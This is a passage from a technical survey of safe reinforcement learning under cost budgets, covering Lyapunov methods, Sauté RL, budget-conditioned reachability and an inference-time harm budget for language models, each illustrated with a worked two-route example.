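2. Calculate the unspent budget and the auxiliary cost, and from them L.
3. At each state, choose the action probabilities with the highest expected Q among those that satisfy the Lyapunov condition. This is a small linear program, as in the backward-value method.
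4. Make the new policy the baseline.

By the argument above, the per-state condition gives the algorithm consistent feasibility. In the version of the example with a second junction, the backward-value program raised the cost from 4 to 8 by changing both junctions at once. An episode in that version has six steps and the unspent budget is 2, so ε is 1/3. With the per-state condition, the agent may go quick with probability 1/15 at each junction, and the new policy has a cost of about 4.67.

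The expected reward also never falls at any state, a property called monotonic improvement. The old policy satisfies the condition everywhere, so it is always among the options, and the agent replaces it only with a policy that is at least as good. The rest of the proof follows ordinary policy iteration. Satija and colleagues had to assume that the old policy was among the options.

The third property is convergence. The rewards converge because they never fall and have an upper bound, but the policies could keep switching between equally good choices. Chow and colleagues prevent this by adding a regulariser to the optimisation problems used to choose ε and the policy. This small extra term gives each problem a single solution, so the sequence of policies converges.

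Safe policy iteration need not converge to the best feasible policy. Suppose that going quick earns 10 at the first junction but only 1 at the second. The best policy uses the whole unspent budget at the first junction, going quick there with probability 0.4, for a reward of 4. Safe policy iteration gives both junctions the same allowance in every round, so both probabilities approach 0.2 and the reward approaches 2.2. Once the budget is used up, the agent can't move it from the second junction to the first, because going slow more often at the second would lower the reward there, and the algorithm doesn't allow an update to lower the reward at any state. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the optimal policy, though they found that it often came close in practice.

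### When the permitted set contains an optimal policy

Chow and colleagues do prove an optimality result, under an assumption about the baseline. Let σ be the largest total variation distance, at any state, between the baseline and an optimal policy, let Dmax be the largest cost of a state, and let T be the maximum episode length. The main part of the assumption is

σ ≤ (d0 − D(x0)) / (2 Dmax T²)

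A further condition tightens the limit if some policy could incur nearly the maximum cost at every step. If both conditions hold, some Lyapunov function has a permitted set that contains an optimal policy. The agent can then find that policy by solving an ordinary Bellman equation restricted to permitted choices. A cumulative limit normally rules out this kind of dynamic programming.

The assumption is hard to verify because σ is the distance to a policy that the agent has not found yet. It is also much stronger than it looks, because Satija and colleagues use the same right-hand side to limit a single update, while here it limits the entire distance to the optimum. In the two-route example, T is 4 because Chow and colleagues count all four states of an episode. The limit for "always slow" is therefore 3/192, or about 0.016, while the actual distance is 0.6.

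Moving the baseline closer to the optimum doesn't help, because its unspent budget shrinks in proportion. If the baseline goes quick with probability 0.6 − g, its distance from the optimum is g and its unspent budget is 5g. The assumption then requires g ≤ 5g/192, which is true only if g is zero.

The same problem arises whenever the budget lowers the best achievable reward. An optimal policy then uses the whole budget, because otherwise the agent could get more reward by mixing in a little of the unconstrained optimum. The baseline's unused budget therefore equals the difference in cost between the baseline and the optimal policy. Changing the policy by σ at each state changes its cost by at most σ Dmax T², but the assumption requires the unused budget to be at least twice that. Only a baseline that is already optimal satisfies this assumption, so the theorem is of little use for the problems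 where a designer would want a constrained method.

The distance between the starting policy and the optimum affects only the claim of optimality. Consistent feasibility requires only that the starting policy be feasible, although Satija and colleagues described the Lyapunov guarantee as dependent on that distance.

### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ways of making a cumulative limit local. The step-wise surrogate divides the budget equally among the time steps and requires the expected cost of the next state to be at most d0/T. Any policy that meets this limit is feasible, but the agent can't offset a high-cost step with low-cost ones. In the two-route example, the per-step limit is 6/4 = 1.5. The routes cost 2 on average, so the start state breaks the limit and no policy qualifies.

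The super-martingale surrogate, from 1998, uses an upper bound on expected future cost and keeps it at d0 or higher at every state before the end. It accepts a policy only if the bound at the start state is at most d0. Under "always slow", the bound is 6 at A and 4 + 6 = 10 at B, which gives 8 at the start. This exceeds d0, so the method rejects the policy even though its true cost is 3.

Chow and colleagues used a 25 × 25 version of the grid world that Satija and colleagues later used, with the same rewards, random moves and 200-step limit. Entering an obstacle cost 1, and the budget was 5. In the planning experiments, the agent knew the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest cost. They varied the share of cells with obstacles from zero to a half and averaged each result over 20 trials.

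| Method | Within the budget? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise surrogate | Yes | Close to the cautious starting policy |
| Super-martingale surrogate | Yes | Close to the cautious starting policy |
| Lagrangian | Not on grids with many obstacles | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Dual linear program | Yes | Optimal |
| Safe policy iteration | Yes | Consistently good |
| Safe value iteration | Yes | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |

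Safe value iteration updates the values by one Bellman step per round instead of evaluating each policy fully. Chow and colleagues attribute its weaker results on crowded grids to numerical instability. The dual linear program solves for the whole policy at once, so its reward serves as the benchmark for the other methods, but it needs far more computing time on large grids.

In further experiments, with budgets of 1 and 5, the agent had to learn without a model and saw either its position or an image of the map. One neural network estimated future cost and another estimated the number of steps left, and the two estimates together give Q_L. The agent solved the small linear program at a sample of states, then trained a policy network to imitate the solutions, a step called distillation.

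These agents started with random policies, so the feasibility guarantee did not cover early training. Once an agent had found a feasible policy, all its later policies stayed within the cost limit, and in some cases the agents earned about as much reward as unconstrained ones. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and broke the limit more, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good penalty weight. The results support the method's central claim, but only on variants of one small grid world.

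### Robots with continuous actions

A robot with continuous states has infinitely many Lyapunov conditions to satisfy, and each involves an average over a continuous range of actions. The 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues offers two ways to handle this. Both discount future costs by a factor γ per step, which makes the effective episode length 1/(1 − γ) and the auxiliary cost

ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D(x0))

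With γ = 0.99 and 10 units of budget unspent, the agent may add 0.1 to the expected cost at each step.

The first approach, parameter projection, restricts the update to the policy network's parameters. Enforcing the condition at every state proved numerically difficult, so the algorithm enforces its average over a sample of visited states. With a constant ε, this average is equivalent to the constraint in constrained policy optimization, the widely used method from the first section. The averaging makes the update practical but gives up the check at each state. Action projection keeps that check by using a safety layer to move each proposed action until its expected cost exceeds that of the baseline's action by at most ε. (The published formula for this correction adds a term that it should subtract, which would push the action further over the limit.)

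Chow and colleagues tested both methods on the cheetah and point-robot tasks that Satija and colleagues later used, and on a four-legged robot gathering apples among bombs. The Lagrangian agents' costs kept fluctuating around the limit, while the Lyapunov agents' costs soon settled below it. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and broke the limit less. Agents trained with DDPG, which reuses old data, usually learned faster than PPO agents, but the PPO agents controlled cost more tightly.

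Results were less reassuring in a navigation task, where a simulated wheeled robot had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away with a limit of 100 on the total energy of its collisions. The Lyapunov agents reached the goal within the limit more often than the others, and kept this advantage in a larger building with more distant goals. But every method, including the Lyapunov ones, settled at an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the task and an overly strict limit.

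They then ran one trained policy on a real robot in an office, where it travelled 500 metres in total and avoided furniture and people. It sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path. This shows that the policy transferred well from simulation, but the trial didn't test safety during learning because the robot wasn't learning during it.

### How much did the Lyapunov condition contribute?

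Both versions include the recovery rule that Satija and colleagues later borrowed for agents that exceed the budget. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) asked whether this rule alone could explain the results. They built an agent that pursued reward without any constraint while within the budget and switched to reducing cost when over it. They compared this agent with constrained policy optimization, Lyapunov action projection and their own method, LBPO.

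LBPO replaces the projection with a logarithmic penalty at each visited state:

−β log( ε − [ Q_D(x, new action) − Q_D(x, old action) ] )

The penalty grows without limit as the extra cost approaches ε, and β sets how cautious the agent is. In practice, the algorithm uses only the slope of the penalty at the current policy, where the extra cost is zero. This slope is proportional to β/ε, so halving the unspent budget doubles the weight the agent gives to cost. Limiting the size of each update keeps this linear approximation reasonable.

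The tests used twelve simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or push boxes around obstacles, with a cost limit of 25. The four tasks with a four-legged robot are not very informative because no constrained agent learned to do them well, so the next table averages the published results for the other eight. Rewards are shown as fractions of the reward an unconstrained PPO agent received.

| Method | Training policies over the limit | Final reward |
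|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 53% | 47% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 55% | 21% |
| Lyapunov action projection | 49% | 30% |
| Recovery rule only | 68% | 45% |
| LBPO | 6% | 38% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery is enough to explain how the two earlier constrained methods behave, but their results support a weaker conclusion. On one box-pushing task, 23% of the policies trained with action projection exceeded the limit, compared with 79% under the recovery rule alone, so projection evidently helped. It was still far from keeping every policy within the limit, and it reduced reward considerably.

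The comparison has weaknesses. The original code was unavailable, so Sikchi and colleagues wrote their own version of action projection, and each result averages only three runs. They also started LBPO from policies they had already trained to keep costs low. On one task, that training failed to find a feasible policy, and 34% of LBPO's policies went over the limit.

"Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization" (LBPO) gives two reasons why action projection breaks the limit. First, each corrected policy depends on the one before it, so the agent must either store every earlier policy or train a network to imitate the latest one, which introduces errors. Second, action projection is sensitive to errors in the estimated costs. A projected action often lies exactly on the boundary, where any underestimate of cost breaks the limit, while LBPO's logarithmic penalty usually keeps the agent some distance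 inside. In a small test problem, action projection's violations rose quickly as the agent had fewer samples for estimating Q_D, and LBPO's rose less.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) identifies an open problem, which is whether L remains a valid bound when a neural network estimates it. The difficulty is greatest in situations unlike the training data, where a network may be confidently wrong. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, also object that designers of complex systems often don't have the feasible policy that the method must start with. Their agent uses several networks to estimate the probability that an action will break the limit, and prefers actions with a low probability. It also stores past observations, which helps when it can see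 only part of its surroundings. In grid worlds with fixed and moving obstacles, the agent received more reward and broke fewer limits. But an estimated probability doesn't prove that a policy is feasible, and an agent without a feasible starting policy still has no guarantee of staying within the limit in its first episodes.

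## What changes when the remaining budget is part of the state?

The backward value function gives the two-route agent only an average past cost at junction C, but the agent could keep count of the cost it has actually incurred. In *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) add the remaining budget to the state, so each decision can depend on how much more cost the agent may incur. They also require the limit to hold almost surely, rather than only in expectation as in the backward-value and Lyapunov methods.

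### Counting down

Because costs are never negative, an episode stays within the budget exactly when its running total does so at every step. This turns one limit on the episode into a limit at each step. Write z for the remaining budget, which starts at d0. After each step the agent updates it:

z′ = (z − d(x)) / γ

The remaining budget z must now stay at or above 0 at all times. After each step, the agent subtracts the cost it incurred from z and divides the result by γ, the discount factor on costs. If γ is 1, the division has no effect. If γ is below 1, later costs count for less, and the division converts the leftover budget into the units of the next step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that incurs a cost of 1.5 out of a budget of 6 has (6 − 1.5) / 0.9 = 5 left.

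Discounting also makes an unused budget grow. With γ = 0.99, if an agent incurs no cost for 100 steps, its budget rises from 6 to 16.4, so its total undiscounted cost can end up far above 6. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, which avoids this.

The new z depends only on the old z and the current step, so the pair (x, z) contains everything the agent needs to know about the past. The agent can again improve its choice at one pair without changing its choices at the others.

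### Turning the limit into a penalty

An ordinary learning algorithm has no way to handle the condition z ≥ 0, so Sootla and colleagues build it into the reward. In terms of rewards, their rule is

reward = r(x, a) if z ≥ 0, and −n if z < 0

where n is a large penalty. (The rule tests z before subtracting the current step's cost, so an episode of fixed length needs one more test at the end.) If n is infinite, any policy with a real chance of overspending is infinitely bad, and the agent will choose one that never overspends if such a policy exists.

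In the two-route example, the agent now sees a different state at C depending on its route:

| Route taken | Budget left at C | Left after quick | Left after slow | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 5 | Quick |
| B | 2 | −4 | 1 | Slow |

The agent goes quick in half of all episodes and earns 5 on average. Each episode costs 5 or 6, so none exceeds the budget. Without z, the agent would earn nothing under this limit. A constraint on expected cost allows a reward of 6, but only if at least one episode in ten goes over the budget.

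An agent that uses the average past cost cannot tell whether its own past cost was low or high. The first backward-value update allowed quick 60% of the time after either route. The agent therefore misses the reward in 40% of its episodes through A, where quick would have kept it within the limit, and exceeds the limit in 60% of its episodes through B.

### What the theorems cover

For any finite n, Sootla and colleagues prove that the augmented problem satisfies a Bellman equation and that an optimal policy depends only on x and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge steadily to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. An optimal policy for that limiting problem is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint if its penalised cost is finite. These results require mild assumptions, namely that the rewards are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and the transition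 probabilities vary continuously.

In practice the agent trains with a finite n, which penalizes overspending but doesn't forbid it. In the two-route example, going quick after B earns 10 and then incurs the penalty, so n has to exceed 10 for the agent to avoid it. If going quick overspent only once in 1,000 attempts, n would have to exceed 10,000. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained with a large n may poorly approximate the almost surely safe policy in some settings.

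The condition z ≥ 0 also checks only the current remaining budget. With a budget of 4.5, the agent would have 0.5 left at C after taking route B, and either action would then exceed the budget. An agent that could choose its route would have to avoid B, and it would learn to do so only because the value function carries the later penalty back to the start. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tracks the budget with the same update but identifies the safe combinations of state and budget separately.

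### How well it worked

The method changes the agent's observations and rewards, so it works as a wrapper around the environment and doesn't change the learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to the standard algorithms PPO, TRPO and SAC, and to two methods that learn a model of the environment. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum with a cost budget of 30, they tested five trained policies per algorithm on 100 episodes each. With the wrapper, PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the limit in every episode. The Lagrangian versions of these algorithms and constrained policy optimization each exceeded it in at least one episode.

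The next table gives costs for two other tasks, based on training episodes. In one, a robot arm with a budget of 10 must avoid a region. In the other, a small robot with a budget of 20 must go around a hazard to reach a goal.

| Method | Arm: mean | Arm: 99th percentile | Robot: mean | Robot: 90th percentile | Robot: 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
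| Constrained policy optimization | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| Lagrangian | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| Limit on the worst episodes | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

On the hazard task, the unconstrained agent already meets the limit on average, but a tenth of its episodes have a cost of 52 or more. The methods that limit the average therefore leave those episodes unchanged. Sauté removes nearly all of these high-cost episodes, and its average task score is only 4–6% below those of the other agents. On the arm task, all the scores are within 1% of each other.

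Some episodes were still unsafe with Sauté. Its mean cost of about 0.2 on the hazard task comes from fewer than 1% of episodes, so those episodes must have an average cost of about 20. In separate tests of the trained policies, a few episodes went over the budget.

Sootla and colleagues also tried keeping the penalty but hiding z from the agent. On the double-pendulum balancing task, the agent's reward dropped sharply and it left much of its budget unspent, like a two-route agent that always goes slow because it can't tell which route it took. Hiding z made little difference on the swing-up task, where every test episode began in nearly the same position, so the agent had spent about the same amount by any given point in the episode.

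### Changing the budget after training

The budget enters the problem only as the starting value of z, so a designer can change it without retraining. The two-route agent's rule is to go quick if at least 6 remains. With a budget of 10, the same rule makes it go quick after either route, which is again the best policy. Sootla and colleagues trained agents on the double pendulum with a budget of 60 and tested them at 40 and 80. These agents did about as well as agents trained for those budgets, except that some episodes went over budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

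Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a similar running count to enforce limits whose strictness falls between that of expected and almost-sure limits. For example, a designer can limit the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget. If this limit is 0.2, the two-route agent can take the quick route after B 10% of the time. Those episodes make up 5% of the total and each exceeds the budget by 4, so the average excess is 0.2. The agent's reward rises from 5 to 5.5.

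In a simulated driving task, their agent's average excess over the budget was almost zero, and it lost fairly little reward. A version that limited only the mean cost often went over the budget, sometimes by more than double. Their agent also earned more reward than all the competing agents on sixteen navigation tasks, so tracking the actual cost need not make an agent overly cautious.

### Why exact budgets are hard to plan for

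Under an almost-sure limit, the best reward can change abruptly with the budget. The two-route agent earns 5 with a budget of 6 and nothing with a budget of 5.99. Under a constraint on expected cost, its reward would fall by only 0.02.

McMahan and Zhu show that this can make planning very hard. Suppose there is only one state, and at each step the agent can take or leave an item with a known reward and cost. Choosing the best set of items within the budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time as the number of items grows. With two budgets, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, so accepting a slightly lower reward doesn't make the problem easier.

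The difficulty depends on how many different running totals the agent may have at the same step. McMahan and Zhu list these totals by working forward from the start, keeping only actions that cannot break the budget at that step. They can then solve the enlarged problem with any standard method. Computing time and their bound on the experience needed for learning both grow in proportion to the number of totals. With whole-number costs and a budget of 25, there are at most 26 totals. But if the costs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every set of choices has a different total, and 15 steps can produce 32,768 totals. Their exact method took about a minute on a 15-step problem.

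They also prove that under this kind of limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal once the agent knows its running total, as in the two-route example.

To save time, the agent can round each cost down to a multiple of some small unit. Over 100 steps, rounding to multiples of 0.05 underestimates the total by at most 5. The policy earns at least the optimal reward but may overspend by up to that amount. With a tolerance of 10% of the budget, 100-step problems took about two seconds to solve. A designer who can't accept any overspending can reduce the budget by the tolerance before planning, but the reward may then drop abruptly. In the two-route example, a tolerance of 0.1 would reduce the reward from 5 to 0. On randomly generated knapsack problems, planning with the full budget and with the reduced one earned similar rewards, so drops this large may be uncommon.

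An agent with a neural network can treat z as one more input instead of listing the totals. But the network then has to learn a value function with sudden jumps. At C, the value is 10 if z is at least 6 and 0 if z is slightly less. A network that smooths out this jump will give inaccurate values for the choice when the agent is close to its limit.

### The agent still overspends while it learns

Sootla and colleagues state that Sauté does not address violations during training. The agent learns to avoid a negative z from the penalty, which it receives only when it exceeds the budget. In the two-route example, an agent that doesn't know the cost of quick has to try it, and if it first does so after route B, that episode's cost is 10. McMahan and Zhu consider learning a feasible policy without any violations along the way an important open question. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented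 Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that protect the agent during training typically assume known or stable dynamics, or a controller that is already safe.

Much the same team tried to reduce these violations with a method called Simmer (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*). They had noticed that agents with smaller budgets went over budget less at the start of training, so Simmer starts with a small budget and raises it towards the true one in one of two ways.

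- **A controller.** After each round of training, the algorithm subtracts the observed cost from a planned budget for that round. It adjusts the next budget by a multiple of this difference plus a smaller multiple of the sum of recent differences. With the settings for the pendulum task, 0.01 and 0.005, an initial overshoot of 10 lowers the next budget by 0.15.
- **A second learner.** A simple learning algorithm chooses whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. It earns 2 for lowering the budget when costs are well above it, and 2 for raising it when costs are well below.

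On the pendulum task, both versions exceeded the limit in considerably fewer episodes than an agent with a fixed budget, but neither prevented a burst of violations at the start. The two-route example shows why. Suppose the true budget is 6 and the training budget is 5. An agent that first tries quick after A receives a penalty without exceeding the true limit. But if it first tries quick after B, the episode's total cost is 10, whatever the training budget is. Sootla and colleagues say the initial burst is unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment.

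They also tested a fixed schedule on six robot tasks, raising an expected budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. They compared it with a Lagrangian method in which a controller sets the weight on cost. Over the whole of training, the scheduled agents incurred 22–30% less cost per step, with similar final costs. Their final rewards were also similar on most tasks, but about 13% lower on one.

Much of this reduction probably comes from the smaller budgets themselves. Episodes in these tasks last 1,000 steps, so the comparison method's typical cost of 2.5 per 100 steps uses the full budget of 25. An agent that spent equal time at budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and used each one fully, would incur a cost of 1.75 per 100 steps. The scheduled agents incurred about 1.8 on most of the tasks. They stayed close to their budgets, but the figures don't show that they exceeded them less often.

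Simmer's experiments also suggest that observing z helps when the limit applies only to the average. On the pendulum task, a Lagrangian PPO agent that could see z kept its mean cost within the limit almost throughout training, while the same agent without z had trouble converging. Sootla and colleagues argue that the optimal policy must depend on z, which is true for almost-sure limits but not for expected ones. Under an expected limit, the two-route agent got no more reward from knowing its route. Observing z more likely helps here by making learning easier, since the agent sees its budget shrink during the episode instead of waiting for the total at the end.

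### Giving the agent a quantile

Yang and colleagues give the policy the running total's quantile instead of the total. The quantile is the share of past costs at that state that are no higher than the agent's. To find it, they train a model that can convert a quantile to a past cost and back. If the model for some state is "past cost = 2 + 10 × quantile", an agent with a past cost of 7 can solve for its quantile, 0.5.

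For a fixed policy, the quantile carries much the same information as z, but z is the more direct quantity for a hard limit because the quantile's meaning changes with the agent's behaviour. In the two-route example, a past cost of 4 at C covers the upper half of the distribution. If the start state led to B three times in four, the same cost would cover the upper three quarters, although the agent would still have exactly 2 of its budget left.

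In a small test, the agent repeatedly chose between an action with a reward and cost of 10 each and one with a reward and cost of 5 each. When the limit of 40 applied to the costliest tenth of episodes, the agent chose the higher-cost action less often as its quantile rose. Its behaviour hardly changed with the quantile when the limit applied to the mean instead.

Yang and colleagues also compared their method, RAC, with Sauté on two tasks with a hard limit: flying a drone around obstacles and assigning jobs to servers within a spending limit. They tried three penalty sizes for Sauté.

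| Method | Drone: reward | Drone: episodes over | Servers: reward | Servers: episodes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | −27 | 100% | −455 | 93% |
| Lagrangian PPO | −30 | 0% | −561 | 46% |
| Sauté, smallest penalty | −31 | 100% | −441 | 89% |
| Sauté, middle penalty | −33 | 100% | −454 | 92% |
| Sauté, largest penalty | −128 | 0% | −471 | 83% |
| RAC | −28 | 0% | −639 | 12% |

On the drone task, Sauté either broke the limit every time or gave up most of its performance, depending on n. In Sootla and colleagues' tests, n mattered much less. On the double pendulum, the mean reward rose from 75 with n = 0 to 84 with n = 1,000, then fell to 76 with n = 100,000, where they suspect numerical problems. At least 95% of episodes stayed within the budget at every setting. Even n = 0 discouraged overspending there, because the agent received no more reward once its budget was gone.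 A designer can't count on n mattering so little elsewhere and may have to search for a workable value on each new task, causing more violations. RAC doesn't guarantee a hard limit either, because it broke the limit on the server task in 12% of episodes.

### Tasks that never end

Some agents run continuously, such as one that controls a wireless transmitter and must keep the average delay below a limit. These agents have no episode for a budget to cover. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) instead adds a running total of past violation, z, to the state. This total rises when the agent does worse than the limit and falls when it does better, so a positive z means that the agent has done worse than the limit overall.

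An infinite penalty for z > 0 would not suit an average limit, because the agent can make up for an early excess later. The reward for each step becomes

r(x, a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where Φ is a penalty on the accumulated violation. It is zero when z is negative, rises slowly at first, and then rises in a straight line. Suppose the curve becomes straight at z = 10 and has a slope of 2 from there on. Moving from z = 5 to z = 6 then costs the agent 1.1, while moving from 20 to 21 costs 2. No further step of the same size ever costs more than that, however far behind the agent is.

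The intermediate penalties cancel in the sum of these rewards, leaving the ordinary total reward minus Φ at the final z. The agent therefore balances its reward against its final accumulated violation. A Lagrangian method strikes a similar balance, but it keeps changing the weight on the constraint, which shifts every value the agent has learned. With these rewards, the formula stays fixed and only z changes. The rule for updating z is also known exactly, so the agent has to learn only the original transition probabilities.

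After T steps, both the regret and the total violation are at most of order √T, with high probability. Earlier algorithms for this general class of problems either had weaker bounds or needed impractical amounts of computation. The guarantee is much weaker than an almost-sure one, since it allows violations throughout learning and lets periods below the limit offset periods above it. It also requires a finite set of states, known rewards and costs, and a known margin by which some policy can satisfy the limit.

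### Limiting harmful output from a language model

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat a language model writing an answer as a decision process with a budget. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A separate cost model scores the text for harm as the answer grows, and the answer's total must not exceed 10. As in Sauté, the remaining budget z becomes part of the state, with a large penalty for running out. Ji and colleagues require z to stay above zero, whereas Sauté also allows zero. Under the stricter rule, the two-route agent could never go quick, because going quick after A would leave z at exactly zero.

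Their system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its possible continuations:

1. The language model proposes several short blocks of text.
2. A small network reads the language model's internal activations and z. It predicts whether any budget will be left at the end of the answer, and how useful the answer will be.
3. The system keeps the blocks with the best predicted usefulness and gives the penalty score to any block that it expects to overspend.
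4. If every block fails, the system samples again and excludes the tokens that the failed blocks had in the same positions.

The prediction in the second step is essential. Ji and colleagues found that adding z to methods that choose one token at a time didn't help. Those methods' choices aren't affected by z until the budget runs out, and by then the methods cannot recover.

The tests used prompts from a standard safety data set. With Beaver-7B, a model that already had safety training, all the answers stayed within the budget and had the highest usefulness scores of any method in the comparison. With Alpaca-7B, which had no such training, 91% of the answers stayed within the budget. The Lagrangian versions of rival methods had reasonable average costs but still produced answers over the limit, and they were overcautious with answers that were already safe.

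The theorem behind the title is that if the penalised problem has an optimal policy with a finite cost, that policy is almost surely safe. InferenceGuard only approximates that policy, using a limited number of samples and a learned predictor, which is how 9% of Alpaca's answers could go over the budget. The budget also limits only the harm that the cost model measures, so a harmful answer counts as safe if the model assigns it a low cost. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) to future work.

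## Can the actions that fit the budget be computed in advance?

An agent that tracks its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL, still has to learn from penalties which actions would make it exceed that budget. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) identify these actions before the agent pursues any reward, using a method called budget-conditioned reachability. The agent first learns the least cost that any policy could achieve after each action in each state. It then allows an action only if this least cost fits within the current budget, and looks for the highest reward among the allowed actions.

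### The least cost of each action

Let D\*(x) be the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve from state x onward, including the cost at x. Let Q\*(x, a) be the same quantity when the agent first takes action a. They satisfy a Bellman equation:

Q\*(x, a) = d(x) + γ × average of D\*(x′)

Here γ is the discount factor on costs, and D\*(x′) is the lowest value of Q\* among the actions at x′. Any standard algorithm can solve this by treating cost as negative reward and ignoring the real reward. If the current budget is b, the agent may take action a only if

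Q\*(x, a) ≤ b

In the two-route example with γ = 1, the least cost is 6 for quick and 1 for slow. D\* is 3 at the start, 1 at A and C, and 5 at B.

The least costs depend only on the environment, so they stay the same while the agent learns to earn reward, and the agent can reuse them for any budget. In the backward-value and Lyapunov methods, the cost values depend on the current policy, so each update changes the condition that the next update must meet. As long as b is at least D\*(x), the agent has at least one allowed action, the one with the lowest least cost.

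### Why subtracting actual costs can fail

If nothing is random, the agent can start with b = d0, subtract each cost as it occurs, and divide the remainder by γ, as in Sauté RL. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a deterministic policy then meets the cumulative limit exactly when it uses only allowed actions, so for these policies the limit at each state is equivalent to the cumulative one.

This argument fails when transitions are random. Q\* is an average over next states, so an action can fit the budget on average and still lead to a state where the remaining budget doesn't cover even the lowest-cost action. Suppose the two-route budget is 4.5 and the quick action leads to a state of cost 4.5 instead of 6. The least average cost at the start is 3, which fits the budget. After route A the agent has 4.5 left, enough for the quick action, but after route B it has only 0.5 left, which is too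 little for either action.

The agent could fall back on the lowest-cost action when no action fits the remaining budget. *RBGA* (2026), a method for controlling robot hands, has a similar rule for choosing between two candidate actions that both exceed the remaining budget. In the example, falling back on slow after B brings the total cost to 5, while going quick after A brings it to 4.5. The average is 4.75, over the limit. The agent exceeds the budget after bad luck and uses all of it after good luck, so the lucky episodes don't make up for the unlucky ones.

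### The soft budget update

Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the subtraction with a soft budget update:

b′ = D\*(x′) + [ b − Q\*(x, a) ] / γ

The bracket is the spare budget, the amount left after the agent sets aside the least cost of its chosen action. The agent's budget at the next state is this amount plus the least cost from that state, so its budget is larger if it lands by chance in a state with a high least cost. With γ = 1, the spare budget falls only when the agent chooses an action whose least cost is above the minimum available.

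The main theorem is that every policy that uses only allowed actions meets the limit on expected discounted cost, provided that some feasible policy exists. The proof has two parts. First, an allowed action has Q\* at most b, so the bracket is never negative and b′ is at least D\*(x′). The agent can therefore always afford the cheapest action at the next state. Second, the budget balances on average:

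d(x) + γ × average of b′ = d(x) + γ × average of D\*(x′) + b − Q\*(x, a) = b

The current budget thus equals the current cost plus the discounted average of the next budget. Repeating this over the whole episode shows that the expected total is at most d0. (If the starting state is random, the agent gets a larger initial budget in expensive starting states and a smaller one in cheap ones, with an average of d0.)

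This is the Lyapunov condition with b in place of L. A baseline policy determines L at each state, whereas b also depends on the agent's earlier choices in the episode.

### Which feasible policies the rule excludes

In the two-route example with a budget of 6, the agent starts with a spare budget of 3, and neither route changes it.

| State | Least cost | Budget, soft update | Budget, subtracting actual costs |
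|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| A | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 after A, 2 after B |

The soft update gives the agent a budget of 4 at C, whichever route it takes there. Quick has a least cost of 6, so the agent is never allowed to choose it and earns nothing. It would earn 5 if it subtracted actual costs instead.

The budget of 4 is correct as an average. The backward-value condition also leaves 4 for C, and the best feasible policy, which takes the quick action with probability 0.6, has an expected cost of exactly 4 from C onward. The rule excludes this policy because it checks each action separately, so the agent can never take an action that exceeds the budget on its own. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their condition can be stricter than the original limit.

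Once the total budget reaches 8, Quick fits within it and the agent's reward jumps from 0 to 10. Half of the agent's episodes then have a cost of 10. The reward is therefore as sensitive to the budget as it is under an almost-sure limit, but the agent is not protected against high-cost episodes.

The loss should be smaller in tasks with many small decisions. If an agent could gain a reward of 1 at each of ten junctions for an extra expected cost of 0.5, a spare budget of 3 would let it do so at six of them. Brahmanage and Kumar also tested the method in a grid world where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. The agent met the limit and earned slightly less than the optimal policy, and the gap closed as its moves became more reliable.

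*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) lets the agent choose each action together with a budget for what follows. At C, the agent could choose at random, going quick 60% of the time with a budget of 6 and slow 40% of the time with a budget of 1. These budgets average 4, so this recovers the best feasible policy, but the agent has to search over budgets as well as actions.

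If the limit must hold almost surely, the agent must account for the worst case instead of the average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) defines the minimal budget of an action as the smallest remaining budget that guarantees the agent can stay within the limit after taking it. At the start of the two-route example, the minimal budget is 5, because route B has a cost of 4 and slow has a cost of 1. With a budget of 4.5, the agent can therefore compute before the first step that no policy is safe.

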